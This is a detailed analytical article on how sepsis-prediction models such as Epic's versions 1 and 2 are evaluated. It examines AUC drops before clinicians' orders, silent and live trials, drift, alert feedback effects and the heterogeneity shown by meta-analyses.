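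To separate the two explanations, Kamran and colleagues built a simple regression model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about current orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 before patients met the sepsis criteria to 0.51 before the first sign of treatment, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for version 1. By this comparison, about three fifths of version 1's drop would have happened even if it had not used orders, because predicting earlier is harder. The remaining 0.06 may reflect its use of orders, although the two models also differ in other ways.

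The AUC of 0.47 probably makes version 1 look somewhat worse than it was. Its 95% confidence interval is 0.46 to 0.48, but a model with no information should score 0.5 in an even test. This test was probably uneven. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, and most had their first order before that, while patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours. The published sensitivities and PPVs imply that version 1 flagged about a fifth of the non-cases under each of the three main cutoffs, which suggests that the team cut short the cases' records but counted the non-cases' scores until discharge.

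To see how this lowers the AUC, imagine a useless model that produces random, independent scores. If a case has *m* scores and a non-case has *n*, each of the *m* + *n* scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the AUC is

*m* / (*m* + *n*).

With two scores for each case and four for each non-case, the AUC is 0.33. The effect is much weaker with real scores because they change slowly, but version 1 must have had some information to reach even 0.47 despite this effect.

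Sensitivity does not have this problem, because it is calculated only from patients with sepsis. Version 1 flagged just one in five of them before a clinician had placed any of the four orders.

### Version 2 before clinicians act

Wong and colleagues ran a similar test on version 2 at their four health systems. If a patient had an order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture before meeting the Sepsis-3 criteria, they moved time zero back to the first such order. They counted only scores from before time zero.

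| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before the Sepsis-3 criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before antibiotics | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before lactate | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| AUC before a culture | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| AUC before any of the three | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median lead time before the criteria | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
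| Median lead time before any of the three | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

The AUC fell by 0.03 at most. Lead time fell more in Oregon, where two thirds of the apparent warning time came after a clinician had already placed an order. For a quarter of the correctly flagged patients there, the model had essentially no lead time over clinicians.

Wong and colleagues also tested version 1 this way on the same visits, and report that, unlike version 2, it did not remain moderately accurate. This is good evidence that version 2 depends less on clinicians' actions, because both versions were tested under the same rule.

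Dutta and colleagues used Kamran and colleagues' method in their test at Mass General Brigham. Discarding scores generated after the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not lower the AUC under Sepsis-3 or ASE, and lowered it slightly under SEP-1. But discarding scores generated after the first lactate order lowered the Sepsis-3 AUC from 0.89 to 0.75.

They conclude that accuracy did not degrade significantly under any of the three definitions. That fairly describes the results for cultures and antibiotics, but the 0.14 drop at the first lactate order is almost as large as version 1's 0.15 drop in Michigan.

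### Why the studies disagree

The three studies tested different versions of the model on different patients, and they also cut off the scores in different ways.

| | Kamran and colleagues | Wong and colleagues | Dutta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Version 1 | Version 2, locally trained | Version 2, locally trained |
| Patients | Admitted patients | Emergency and admitted patients | Emergency and admitted patients |
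| Usual time zero | CDC or SEP-1 criteria met | Sepsis-3 criteria met | First qualifying culture or antibiotic (Sepsis-3) |
| Orders used as cutoffs | Antibiotics, fluids, cultures, lactate | Antibiotics, cultures, lactate | Antibiotics, cultures, lactate |
| AUC before the usual time zero | 0.62 | 0.82–0.92 | 0.89 |
| AUC before orders | 0.47 | 0.80–0.90 | No decrease for cultures or antibiotics, 0.75 for lactate |

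When Dutta and colleagues also excluded scores from after cultures or antibiotics, the AUC fell only under SEP-1, mostly because of how they set time zero. Under Sepsis-3, they set it at the first qualifying culture or antibiotic, so their ordinary AUC already leaves out nearly all the scores that the extra cutoff would remove. Their time zero for ASE works much the same way. Under SEP-1, time zero depends on inflammation and organ dysfunction, which can come after the first culture or antibiotic.

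The unchanged AUC is therefore weak evidence that version 2 ignores these orders. But it does mean that version 2's ordinary AUC of 0.89 was already close to its before-treatment AUC, unlike version 1's 0.62.

The lactate result is harder to interpret because the AUPRC moved the other way, rising from 0.24 to 0.38. A model that had merely lost useful information should do worse on both measures. One possible explanation is that the cutoff changed which patients were in the test. If the scores of cases and non-cases follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.75 with sepsis in 2.9% of visits gives an AUPRC of only about 0.10. An AUPRC of 0.38 would require sepsis in roughly 15% of visits. (For patients admitted from the emergency department, the same approximation gives 0.28, close to the measured 0.26.)

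Sepsis would be about that common if the analysis included only visits with a lactate order. Those patients are generally sicker and harder to tell apart, like patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom the AUC was also 0.75. Much of the drop would then come from case mix rather than from losing clues about what doctors suspected. This explanation is uncertain, because Dutta and colleagues do not describe such a restriction and their results for cultures and antibiotics show no similar shift.

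Patients also differed in how long they were observed. Kamran and colleagues studied only admitted patients, whereas Wong and colleagues included people who went home from the emergency department. These non-cases had shorter stays and were healthier, which tends to keep the AUC high even after a cutoff has shortened the cases' records.

If a doctor orders a lactate within minutes of a patient's arrival, there may be no earlier score to evaluate, especially because Wong and colleagues discarded version 2's first-hour scores when no blood count was available. Excluding these patients would restrict the test to cases that clinicians recognized more slowly, while counting them as missed would lower the AUC. The researchers do not say which they did.

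Version 2's alerts were also live at the four health systems. An alert could prompt a nurse or doctor to order a lactate, and the score would then correctly count as coming before the clinician acted. Hospitals want alerts to prompt action, but this makes the model's lead over unaided clinicians look longer than it would have been if staff had never seen the alerts. This could not happen at Mass General Brigham, where clinicians did not see the scores.

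These orders are also imperfect signs that a doctor suspects sepsis. Doctors measure lactate for other reasons, such as injury or heart failure, and give antibiotics before surgery. In Michigan, a quarter of the antibiotic orders for patients with sepsis came more than 11 hours before the patient met the sepsis criteria. Some of those orders may have been for an earlier problem, and counting only the scores before them would penalize a model for failing to predict sepsis that had not yet begun to develop. But a doctor may also be worried about a patient long before ordering anything.

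### Whether an alert after suspicion can help

A model's use of orders is not a flaw in itself. An order reflects the judgment of a clinician who has examined the patient, and combining that judgment with vital signs and laboratory results may identify sepsis more accurately than either alone. The alert may also inform someone who doesn't know what that clinician suspected, such as a pharmacist or a nurse starting the next shift.

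The best evidence for this view is a randomized trial of Epic's early-warning score in MetroHealth's emergency department. Patients received either standard care or care in which physicians and pharmacists also saw the alert. According to MetroHealth, patients whose alerts were shown received antibiotics significantly faster than similar patients whose alerts stayed hidden, and spent more days alive and out of hospital. Barey, the Epic director, told Siwicki that they received antibiotics almost an hour sooner.

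Yasir Tarabichi of MetroHealth, who later worked on the four-system study, argued that testing the score "in isolation" does not reflect how hospitals would use it. The trial took place in 2021 or earlier, before Epic released version 2, so a model that performed poorly in Michigan before treatment began seems to have sped up treatment in Cleveland.

The study Healio describes found no effect of version 1 on the time to antibiotics. It was retrospective and much smaller than a typical hospital's yearly count of sepsis cases, so the randomized trial is stronger evidence. But the trial tested an alert together with a pharmacist's response, and the pharmacists may account for much of the gain. The trial also ended early because the results were good, which tends to exaggerate the benefit.

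An alert is most likely to help between the first test and the first treatment. A doctor who has ordered a lactate may still be undecided, and an alert could lead them to order the antibiotic sooner. An alert after the antibiotic order can't do that, although it might prompt other care. On this view, the first antibiotic order is a fairer cutoff than the first lactate. Version 2's AUC before antibiotics was 0.81 to 0.92 in the four-system study. Version 1's AUC before antibiotics or fluids was only 0.55 in Michigan, so it was low there even with a cutoff based on treatment.

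The choice of cutoff also affects comparisons between vendors. Kamran and colleagues' strictest rule would exclude every ImmunoScore result, leaving no AUC to calculate, because every patient in its published tests already had a blood-culture order. ImmunoScore's AUC of 0.81 is therefore not comparable with the 0.80 to 0.90 that version 2 reached before clinicians had acted.

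## How the test is run

A vendor can test a sepsis model on records it set aside during development, on another hospital's past records, on current patients without showing anyone the scores, or on current patients whose doctors and nurses receive the alerts.

| Test | Example | AUC | New hospital? | Live data? | Could the alerts change care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out development records | Sepsis Watch at Duke | 0.88 | No | No | No |
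| Another hospital's past records | Sepsis Watch in Ohio, in Valan and colleagues | 0.92 | Yes | No | No |
| Silent live run | Epic version 2, in Dutta and colleagues | 0.89 | No, trained there | Yes | No |
| Live run with visible alerts | Epic version 2, in Wong and colleagues | 0.82–0.92 | No, trained there | Yes | Yes |

Testing on held-out records can reveal a model that has merely memorized its training patients. But the test patients usually had the same doctors, laboratory and record system as the training patients, so a good result is weak evidence that the model will work at other hospitals. Another hospital's past records are a better test, although they may contain corrections and late entries that a live system would not have had.

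*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines silent evaluation as testing a model in its intended setting without affecting patient care. This kind of test uses the data the software will receive in practice, but it can't show whether staff would respond to the alerts or whether patients would benefit. Hospitals have no standard way of doing it. The review found huge variation in how they run silent trials and what they measure, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). A live run with visible alerts can show how staff respond, but those responses can distort the AUC.

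### One product, many fitted models

Mass General Brigham fitted version 2 of Epic's model to about 250,000 of its own patient visits, so the AUC of 0.89 applies to a copy that no other health system uses. A copy fitted to another health system's visits could give the same patient a different score.

External validation usually means testing a finished model on patients from somewhere else. Mass General Brigham's test patients came from a later period than its training patients, but from the same health system. The result is good evidence of how the locally trained copy works there, but for other buyers it is evidence only that Epic's training procedure can produce an accurate model.

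Local training is optional, and the Tufts hospitals in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* ran Epic's "global" version, which has not been adjusted to the buyer's records. At a threshold that caught 62% of cases, the PPV at Tufts was 14.5%, compared with 20% at Mass General Brigham at a threshold that caught 60%. Sepsis was slightly more common at Tufts, so prevalence does not explain the lower PPV. The false-alarm rate was 12.4% at Tufts and, calculated from the published figures, about 7% at Mass General Brigham.

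Local training may explain some of that difference, but the tests also differed. Tufts only counted scores from the last eight hours before sepsis began and used the shorter qSOFA score to identify organ dysfunction.

A small hospital may have too few cases to train a reliable copy on its own. Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals together had only 102 of the system's 5,832 Sepsis-3 cases during the five-and-a-half-month study. The shared model had an AUC of 0.89 at those two hospitals, but it was trained mostly on records from larger ones.

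### Patients the test leaves out

A model can have a good AUC even if it is useless for a large group of patients, if the test excludes them. Following Epic's advice about early scores, Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available. In Michigan, this removed about 580 patients, or 30.1% of sepsis cases.

To see how much this could matter, suppose the model ranks the excluded patients no better than chance, so each has an even chance of scoring above a patient without sepsis. Michigan's AUC for all its sepsis cases would then be

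(0.699 × 0.82) + (0.301 × 0.50) = 0.72.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Reported AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC if the model ranks excluded cases by chance | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

MetroHealth has the highest reported AUC, but Emory would overtake it. The real scores for these patients may be better than chance, since Epic described them as highly variable rather than random. But if the software gave no usable score, these patients would rank below nearly everyone else and the AUC would be even lower.

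The share of cases excluded also depends on the laboratory. Wong and colleagues point out that some hospitals can draw and process a blood count within the first hour more consistently than others. A hospital with a slow laboratory could exclude more early cases and report the same AUC as a faster one, even though the system would protect its patients less.

The percentage of hospital visits a study excludes can understate the percentage of sepsis cases it excludes. The Tufts researchers removed 206 visits, less than 1% of the total, because of missing or badly timed scores. But 119 of those were sepsis cases in which the first score arrived only when sepsis began, and they made up about one in ten of all the sepsis cases.

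### Finished records and live data

Suppose a nurse measures a patient's pulse at 12:10 but does not enter it until 13:00. The finished record may show only the time of measurement. A test on past records would then give the model the pulse 50 minutes before a live system could have used it.

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of such differences on a model for *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that patients can catch in hospital. The team ran the model silently at the University of Michigan for a year from July 2020, then scored the same 26,864 hospital stays again using data from the university's research database. The AUC was 0.767 with live data and 0.783 with the database, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

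The year before, the model's AUC on database records had been 0.778. A hospital that saw the AUC drop from 0.778 to 0.767 might blame changes in its patients or their care, but the second database test allows the drop to be split into two parts:

0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767) = −0.005 + 0.016.

The model did slightly better in the second year when tested on database records, so the drop came from the switch to live data. Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77% differed between the two sources at least once, and 20% differed more than 1% of the time. The live system also failed to run on 10 of 356 days. Most of the hospital stays with very different scores in the two tests included many of those days.

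The infection model made one prediction a day and could tolerate delays of up to eight hours in some data, but delays could matter more for a sepsis model that produces a score every 15 minutes. SepsisFinder's AUC of 0.95 and Sepsis Watch's 0.92 in Ohio both came from past records, so neither shows how the software would perform with late or missing data. The tests of Epic's version 2 at Mass General Brigham, Tufts and the four health systems used scores the software produced in real time.

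### How alerts change the test

Under Sepsis-3, a patient can count as a case only after clinicians order a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both. Suppose a man with heart failure is breathing fast and his kidney function is getting worse. His doctor responds to an alert by taking cultures and starting antibiotics as a precaution. The man has no infection, but he now meets the definition of sepsis, and the false alarm counts as a correct prediction.

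A correct alert can also count as a false alarm. If it prompts early antibiotics that prevent the patient's organs from failing, the patient may never meet the definition of sepsis.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 50 would develop sepsis if staff received no alerts. The system flags 30 of those 50 and 95 of the other 950. The table shows how the results could change once staff respond to the alerts. The AUC is calculated from the alerts alone, as the average of sensitivity and specificity.

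| | Cases counted | Flagged cases | PPV | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent run | 50 | 30 | 24% | 0.75 |
| Alerts lead staff to label 20 more patients as septic | 70 | 50 | 40% | 0.82 |
| Treatment after alerts prevents 15 cases | 35 | 15 | 12% | 0.66 |

The model gives the same scores in every row. A hospital that judged it by AUC would prefer the second row, where staff gave 20 patients unnecessary antibiotics, to the third, where the alerts prevented 15 cases of sepsis.

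*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) describes a simulation of the effect in the third row. The three first published it with Karandeep Singh in *Challenges in the Postmarket Surveillance of Clinical Prediction Models* (*NEJM AI*, 2025). They used a published hospital model not designed for sepsis and simulated doctors treating some of the flagged patients who had originally gone untreated. The simulated treatment prevented the bad outcome in some of those patients.

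As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the model's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, and its AUPRC fell from 0.36 to almost zero. The lowest values occur when nearly every alert leads to treatment that nearly always works, which is far from realistic for sepsis. But even a smaller drop could lead a hospital to replace a model that was helping patients.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* argues that a model can keep a good AUC while causing harm. With sepsis, for example, a low score might reassure a doctor who would otherwise have ordered cultures and antibiotics. If neither is ever ordered, the patient does not count as a case under Sepsis-3, and the low score looks correct.

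Wong and colleagues acknowledge that live alerts may have inflated version 2's accuracy in their study, but they report that sepsis was about as common after the switch to version 2 as before. This comparison is a useful check because live alerts can change the number of cases. In the example, extra labels raised it from 50 to 70, and prevented cases lowered it to 35. If the two effects had canceled out, the PPV and the AUC calculated from the alerts would not have changed either.

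The check has a weakness because version 1 had been alerting staff before the switch. Cases that staff labeled because of version 2's alerts could have replaced cases they had labeled because of version 1's, leaving the total about the same. The effect of alerts on labeling could also have favored version 2 in the comparison, since staff saw only its alerts during the study. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

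Live alerts probably do not account for most of version 2's accuracy. Its AUC was 0.89 in Mass General Brigham's silent run, within the range of 0.82 to 0.92 at the four health systems. The patients and fitted models differed, so the comparison can't rule out a modest effect of the alerts.

A hospital could avoid the problem by hiding alerts for randomly chosen patients, as MetroHealth did in its trial. Ansari and colleagues warn that doing this permanently raises ethical concerns once doctors rely on the alerts. They propose estimating how much the alerts changed the number of cases, then correcting for it:

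corrected PPV = observed PPV − (change in the share of patients with the outcome ÷ share of patients flagged).

In the third row of the example, prevention cut the share of patients with sepsis by 1.5 percentage points, and the system flagged 12.5% of patients. The corrected PPV is 12% + (1.5 ÷ 12.5), or 24%, the same as in the silent run.

In practice, nobody knows how many cases the alerts prevented. The hospital would have to estimate the number from the effect of treatment, which is hard to measure because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients first. The method also works only for models that make one prediction per patient or visit, so it does not suit Epic's repeated scores. Sepsis adds another difficulty because antibiotics are both the treatment and part of the Sepsis-3 definition.

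### Drift

A model can also become less accurate as patients, treatments and record-keeping change, a process called drift. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC and AUPRC for each week of their five-and-a-half-month study and found no drift, but a hospital may use such a system for years.

Longer studies have found that model performance drifts over time. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* examined a model that predicted sepsis four hours after patients entered intensive care. Its developers trained it on records from 2008 to 2010, then tested it on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients in the later period, 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than in the earlier period.

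During the first wave of COVID-19, sepsis alert patterns suddenly changed so much that one hospital temporarily turned its alerts off, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

Calibration can be a better measure than the AUC for detecting drift. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* cites a study of four clinical AI systems in use, in which calibration worsened earlier and more consistently than the ability to rank patients, which the AUC measures. If every patient's score gradually rose by the same amount, the AUC would stay the same while staff received more alerts.

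Retraining can reduce the decline in a model's AUC over time. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, a model for predicting children's hospital admissions had an AUC of 0.852 in 2019. In 2024, its AUC was 0.799 without retraining and 0.838 with weekly retraining.

But the recent records used for retraining can reflect the effects of earlier alerts. ACP Internist describes a simulation, based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions, in which predictive models reduced their own accuracy and that of other models. At the four health systems Wong and colleagues studied, the records used to train version 2 probably included some patients who had cultures taken or received antibiotics because of a version 1 alert.

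### Documents only customers can see

The published accounts of Epic's own AUCs for version 2 omit much of this information. For example, neither Dutta and colleagues nor Wong and colleagues say whether Epic tested the model on held-out records.

The answer may be in the "model brief" that Epic posts on its customer website, which most outsiders can't read. The FDA's files on ImmunoScore and TREWS are public.

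The published accounts also leave unclear whether Epic applied its own blood-count rule when it calculated these AUCs. If it did, the figures leave out some of the earliest sepsis cases, and a reader without access to Epic's documents cannot estimate how many.

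## What the meta-analyses show

Hospitals that cannot see a vendor's documents can turn to meta-analyses, which combine the results of many published tests. The average AUCs they report for sepsis prediction range from 0.65 to 0.91. The lowest is for version 1 of Epic's model in external tests, and the highest is for a collection of mostly research models, nearly all tested on past records.

### Averages and prediction intervals

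A meta-analysis pools AUCs by taking a weighted average. In the usual "random-effects" method, each result has a weight of

1 / (*v* + τ²),

where *v* is the variance expected from chance in that test and τ² is the variance of the true AUCs across tests. Statisticians call this second kind of variation heterogeneity. In sepsis studies it comes from differences in patients, definitions, horizons and methods, as well as from the models themselves. If heterogeneity is much larger than chance, the weights are nearly equal, and a hospital with 34,000 patients counts about as much as one with 234,000.

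*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, by a team at Northwell Health in New York, covers 22 external validation studies of Epic's prediction tools, with 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. Three of the studies tested version 1 of the sepsis model and supplied 11 AUCs, which ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

The simple average of those 11 values is 0.65 and their standard deviation is 0.063. A 95% confidence interval for the average is

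0.65 ± 2.23 × 0.063 / √11 = 0.61 to 0.69,

which is almost the same as the published interval of 0.61 to 0.70. A 95% prediction interval covers the likely AUC at one more hospital. It has to allow for the differences between hospitals (0.063) as well as the uncertainty in the average (0.063 / √11 = 0.019):

0.65 ± 2.26 × √(0.063² + 0.019²) = 0.50 to 0.80.

A hospital wants to know how the software will perform on its own patients, so the prediction interval is more useful to it than the average. More studies would not narrow that interval much. With 100 hospitals and the same spread between hospitals, the confidence interval for the average would shrink to about 0.64 to 0.66, but the prediction interval would still run from 0.52 to 0.77.

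Most meta-analyses instead describe heterogeneity with I², the percentage of the variation between results that chance does not explain. For Epic's sepsis model it was 99.7%. A value this high shows that the hospitals' AUCs differ, but the prediction interval is needed to show by how much, because I² also depends heavily on the size of the studies. For example, if each hospital's AUC had a standard error of 0.005 and the true AUCs had a standard deviation of 0.02, I² would be 94%, even though nearly all the hospitals would be within 0.04 of the average.

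### Epic's tools and Epic's reply

The Northwell team compared its averages with the AUCs in Epic's own documents.

| Epic tool | Epic's AUC | Pooled AUC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration index | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care index | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Patient no-show | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |

The deterioration index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, performed about as well in outside tests as in Epic's, possibly because both events, unlike the onset of sepsis, leave little room for disagreement when hospitals record them. But the AUC of the end-of-life index, which also predicts death, fell a long way in outside tests. Two of its three outside studies included only cancer patients, whose risks are probably more alike than those of Epic's test patients.

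The sepsis average comes from only two health systems, despite its patient count of 922,754. Nine of the 11 AUCs come from a single hospital network, and the other two come from the University of Michigan. One Michigan study's period falls entirely within the other's, so the pool probably counts many patients twice. The prediction interval of 0.50 to 0.80 is likely to be too narrow for a third health system. Version 1 reached 0.83 in Greenville and 0.84 at the best of the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, both above that interval.

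The Greenville result is not in the pool, perhaps because the Northwell team excluded studies that focused on the effects of an intervention. Adding it would raise the simple average only from 0.65 to 0.66 but would widen the prediction interval to 0.48–0.85, which contains Epic's entire range. Version 1 therefore performed worse on average than Epic reported, but an individual hospital could still have matched Epic's figures.

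The team also had to choose one AUC from each study. For the Michigan study of scores before treatment, it chose 0.62, the AUC for scores recorded before patients met the sepsis criteria. The simple average would have changed only slightly, to 0.67 with that study's AUC for all scores up to discharge (0.87) or to 0.63 with its AUC for scores before any sign of treatment (0.47).

The Northwell team found no significant risk of bias in the three sepsis studies, but it warned that the true average could be even lower if researchers are less likely to publish poor results.

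An Epic spokesperson replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that the studies had mostly tested first-generation models. The spokesperson added that the current sepsis model has built-in features for adapting it to each site and that researchers had independently validated it across four health systems.

Epic is right that the AUC of 0.65 does not describe version 2. The study Epic was citing, by Wong and colleagues, found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for that version. Outside tests that count each visit once have so far matched or exceeded Epic's own range for version 2, except Michigan's, which found 0.82. The Northwell team found that Epic's figures tend to be too high, but that finding does not extend to version 2 when each visit is counted once.

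The improvement is smaller than comparing 0.65 with 0.82 to 0.92 suggests, because version 1 had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 when Wong and colleagues ran it on the same visits. It probably did better there than in the Northwell pool partly because their study included people who went home from the emergency department, while the pooled studies covered admitted patients.

Epic's reply also does not explain the gap for version 1, which more than 100 organizations were still using in August 2025. The two sides agree that local testing is needed. The spokesperson said the paper's central finding was consistent with the guidance Epic gives customers. According to the Northwell team, that guidance recommends fitting version 2 to at least 35,000 hospital or emergency department visits.

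### Tests over the whole stay and at new hospitals

*A methodological systematic review of validation and performance of sepsis real-time prediction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined 91 studies of models that update their predictions during a hospital stay. Only 50 (54.9%) tested a model over the whole stay and reported both kinds of measure that Wang and colleagues consider necessary, one for the model's predictions and one for the consequences of those predictions.

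The median AUC fell as the tests became more demanding. It was 0.886 for predictions six hours before onset, 0.861 at 12 hours, and 0.783 when researchers tested models over the whole stay on patients from elsewhere. The share of pairs ranked in the wrong order therefore rose from about 11% to 22%.

The review also collected Utility Scores, a measure from a 2019 prediction contest that rewards timely alerts and penalizes missed cases and false alarms. A perfect system scores 1 and a system that never alerts scores 0. The median was 0.381 in internal tests and −0.164 in external ones, so under the contest's rules the typical model at a new hospital did worse than no alerts. The contest organizers chose the penalties, though, and a hospital that cared more about missed cases than false alarms might judge the models differently.

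These medians come from different groups of studies, so they do not measure how far any one model fell. They also do not separate the effect of moving to new patients from the effect of testing over the whole stay. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Predictive Modeling for Early Detection of Sepsis in Hospitalized Patients* gives some evidence of how far individual models fall on new patients. About 40% of its 52 studies included external validation, where performance dropped by 5 to 10 points. In one of them, the AUC of a model based on blood counts fell from 0.872 to between 0.805 and 0.845.

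*Early detection of sepsis using machine learning algorithms* (Yadgarov, Landoni and colleagues, 2024) and *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments* (Zhang, Kirchler and Wang, 2026) both found no clear link between external validation and AUC. But both meta-analyses compared studies that had external validation with studies that did not, and those studies differed in many other ways. A drop in the same model's AUC when it is tested on new patients is better evidence of how external validation affects AUC.

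### Three averages with nearly the same spread

Reviewers have known for years that published AUCs vary widely. A 2020 meta-analysis by Fleuren and colleagues found AUCs of 0.68 to 0.99 in intensive care, 0.87 to 0.97 in emergency departments and 0.96 to 0.98 elsewhere in hospital, according to *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock*. More recent meta-analyses include more studies, but the AUCs they report are no closer together.

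| Meta-analysis | What it pooled | Pooled AUC (95% confidence interval) | 95% prediction interval | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yadgarov and colleagues | 73 studies, two thirds in intensive care | 0.83 (0.81–0.84) | About 0.69–0.96 | Over 95% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 98 models from 36 emergency department studies | 0.87 (0.86–0.88) | About 0.67–0.96 | 99.94% |
| *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* | 34 studies from all parts of the hospital | 0.91 (0.89–0.93) | 0.66–0.98 | 99.98% |

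(The first two prediction intervals are rough calculations from the published results.)

The three prediction intervals are almost identical. Based on any of them, a model like those in the pool could have an AUC anywhere from under 0.70 to over 0.95 at a new hospital, a range that includes nearly every figure vendors have reported. The confidence intervals do not overlap, which might suggest that sepsis models do better in one group of studies than another, but the prediction intervals show almost no difference in the range to expect at a new hospital.

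The evidence behind the averages is also weak. Yadgarov and colleagues judged 30 of their 73 studies to be at high risk of bias, mainly because the studies described patients poorly and used differing definitions of sepsis. In *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, seven of the 34 studies were at high risk and the other 27 raised some concerns. Zhang and colleagues rated the certainty of their evidence as low overall, and only seven of their 36 studies detailed treatments that could have influenced the predictions.

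Zhang and colleagues' average also mixes different tasks. Only 19 of the 36 studies predicted the onset of sepsis, and most of the others predicted death or septic shock. For onset alone, the pooled AUC was 0.90. Models tested against diagnosis codes had an average AUC of 0.93, the highest for any sepsis definition, which is consistent with the high AUC for Epic's version 1 in Greenville. Zhang and colleagues suggest that codes correspond to a later stage of sepsis, after clinicians have confirmed it, while Sepsis-3 detects earlier changes that are harder to predict.

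AUCs range from 0.73 to 0.98 across the 20 intensive-care studies in *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*. *Artificial intelligence based predictive models for early sepsis detection in intensive care*, a 2026 scoping review, offers one reason for the highest values. Many models described as early predictors use measurements taken close to onset, or scores such as SOFA that are designed to recognize existing organ failure.

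Many of the intensive-care studies also share patients. Several used MIMIC-III, a public collection of records from one Boston hospital, so differences between hospitals cannot explain why their AUCs range from 0.81 to 0.98. The studies used different sets of patients from those records, from 142 in one to more than 48,000 in another, and their models predicted sepsis between one and 24 hours ahead. When the reviewers kept only one study for each public database, the pooled AUC hardly changed, at 0.92, and the prediction interval was still 0.68 to 0.99.

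Pooling can introduce new errors. The review lists an AUC of 0.948 at 48 hours before onset for the study by Burdick and colleagues, but that study's external AUC at 48 hours was 0.75. The higher value presumably comes from a shorter horizon or different patients. The review included it in the average for long-range predictions, which may be one reason they looked more accurate than short-range ones. The review also lists Sepsis-3 as the definition in the 2015 paper on TREWScore, although Sepsis-3 was not published until 2016 and TREWScore predicted septic shock.

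Some reviewers chose not to pool results. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Predictive Modeling for Early Detection of Sepsis in Hospitalized Patients* has "meta-analysis" in its full title, but its team judged the studies too different to pool. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about its eight studies. Not pooling is reasonable if the goal is a single average, but pooling also produces a prediction interval, which shows buyers how far performance in a new setting may differ from that average.

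### Few commercial products in the pools

The Northwell review is the only one of these meta-analyses limited to products that hospitals can buy, and its sepsis results cover only one product. At least seven of the 34 studies in *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* tested a commercial or licensed system or an early version of one. Two were of TREWS and its predecessor TREWScore, three of Dascena's algorithms, and the others of NAVOY Sepsis and Sepsis Watch. Only TREWS and NAVOY Sepsis were running on current patients.

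TREWS had an AUC of 0.97 across several hospitals, while NAVOY Sepsis had an AUC of 0.80 among 304 intensive-care patients. The two studies had very different patients, so the gap does not show that TREWS is the better product. NAVOY's maker had earlier reported an AUC of 0.90.

None of the pooled studies tested Epic's model or ImmunoScore, although the review discusses both, so the average AUC of 0.91 is a poor benchmark for either. The review team includes staff of AITRICS, a medical AI company in Seoul, but it warns against relying on the average or buying a system because of its AUC alone.

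### Whether a ranking of algorithms is sound

Yadgarov and colleagues ranked types of algorithm rather than only averaging results, and placed neural networks and decision trees at the top. They used a network meta-analysis, which starts from comparisons within individual studies, where every algorithm is tested on the same patients with the same definition of sepsis.

Suppose one study finds that a neural network's AUC is 0.05 higher than that of logistic regression, and another finds that decision trees beat logistic regression by 0.03. A network meta-analysis would infer that neural networks beat decision trees by 0.02, even if no study had compared them directly. This is better than comparing raw averages, because a group of patients who are easy to classify raises the AUCs of both algorithms in a study, and much of that effect cancels out when one AUC is subtracted from the other.

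The inference works only if each gap would be about the same in the other study, which is often untrue in sepsis prediction. When Lauritsen and colleagues tested algorithms on Danish records, extra trees beat XGBoost by 0.13 at a fixed time before onset but lost to it by 0.19 when predicting throughout the stay. Averaging the two results would put XGBoost ahead by 0.03, which is off by 0.16 for each task. Cohen and colleagues found in Boston that changing the definition of onset can also alter the gaps.

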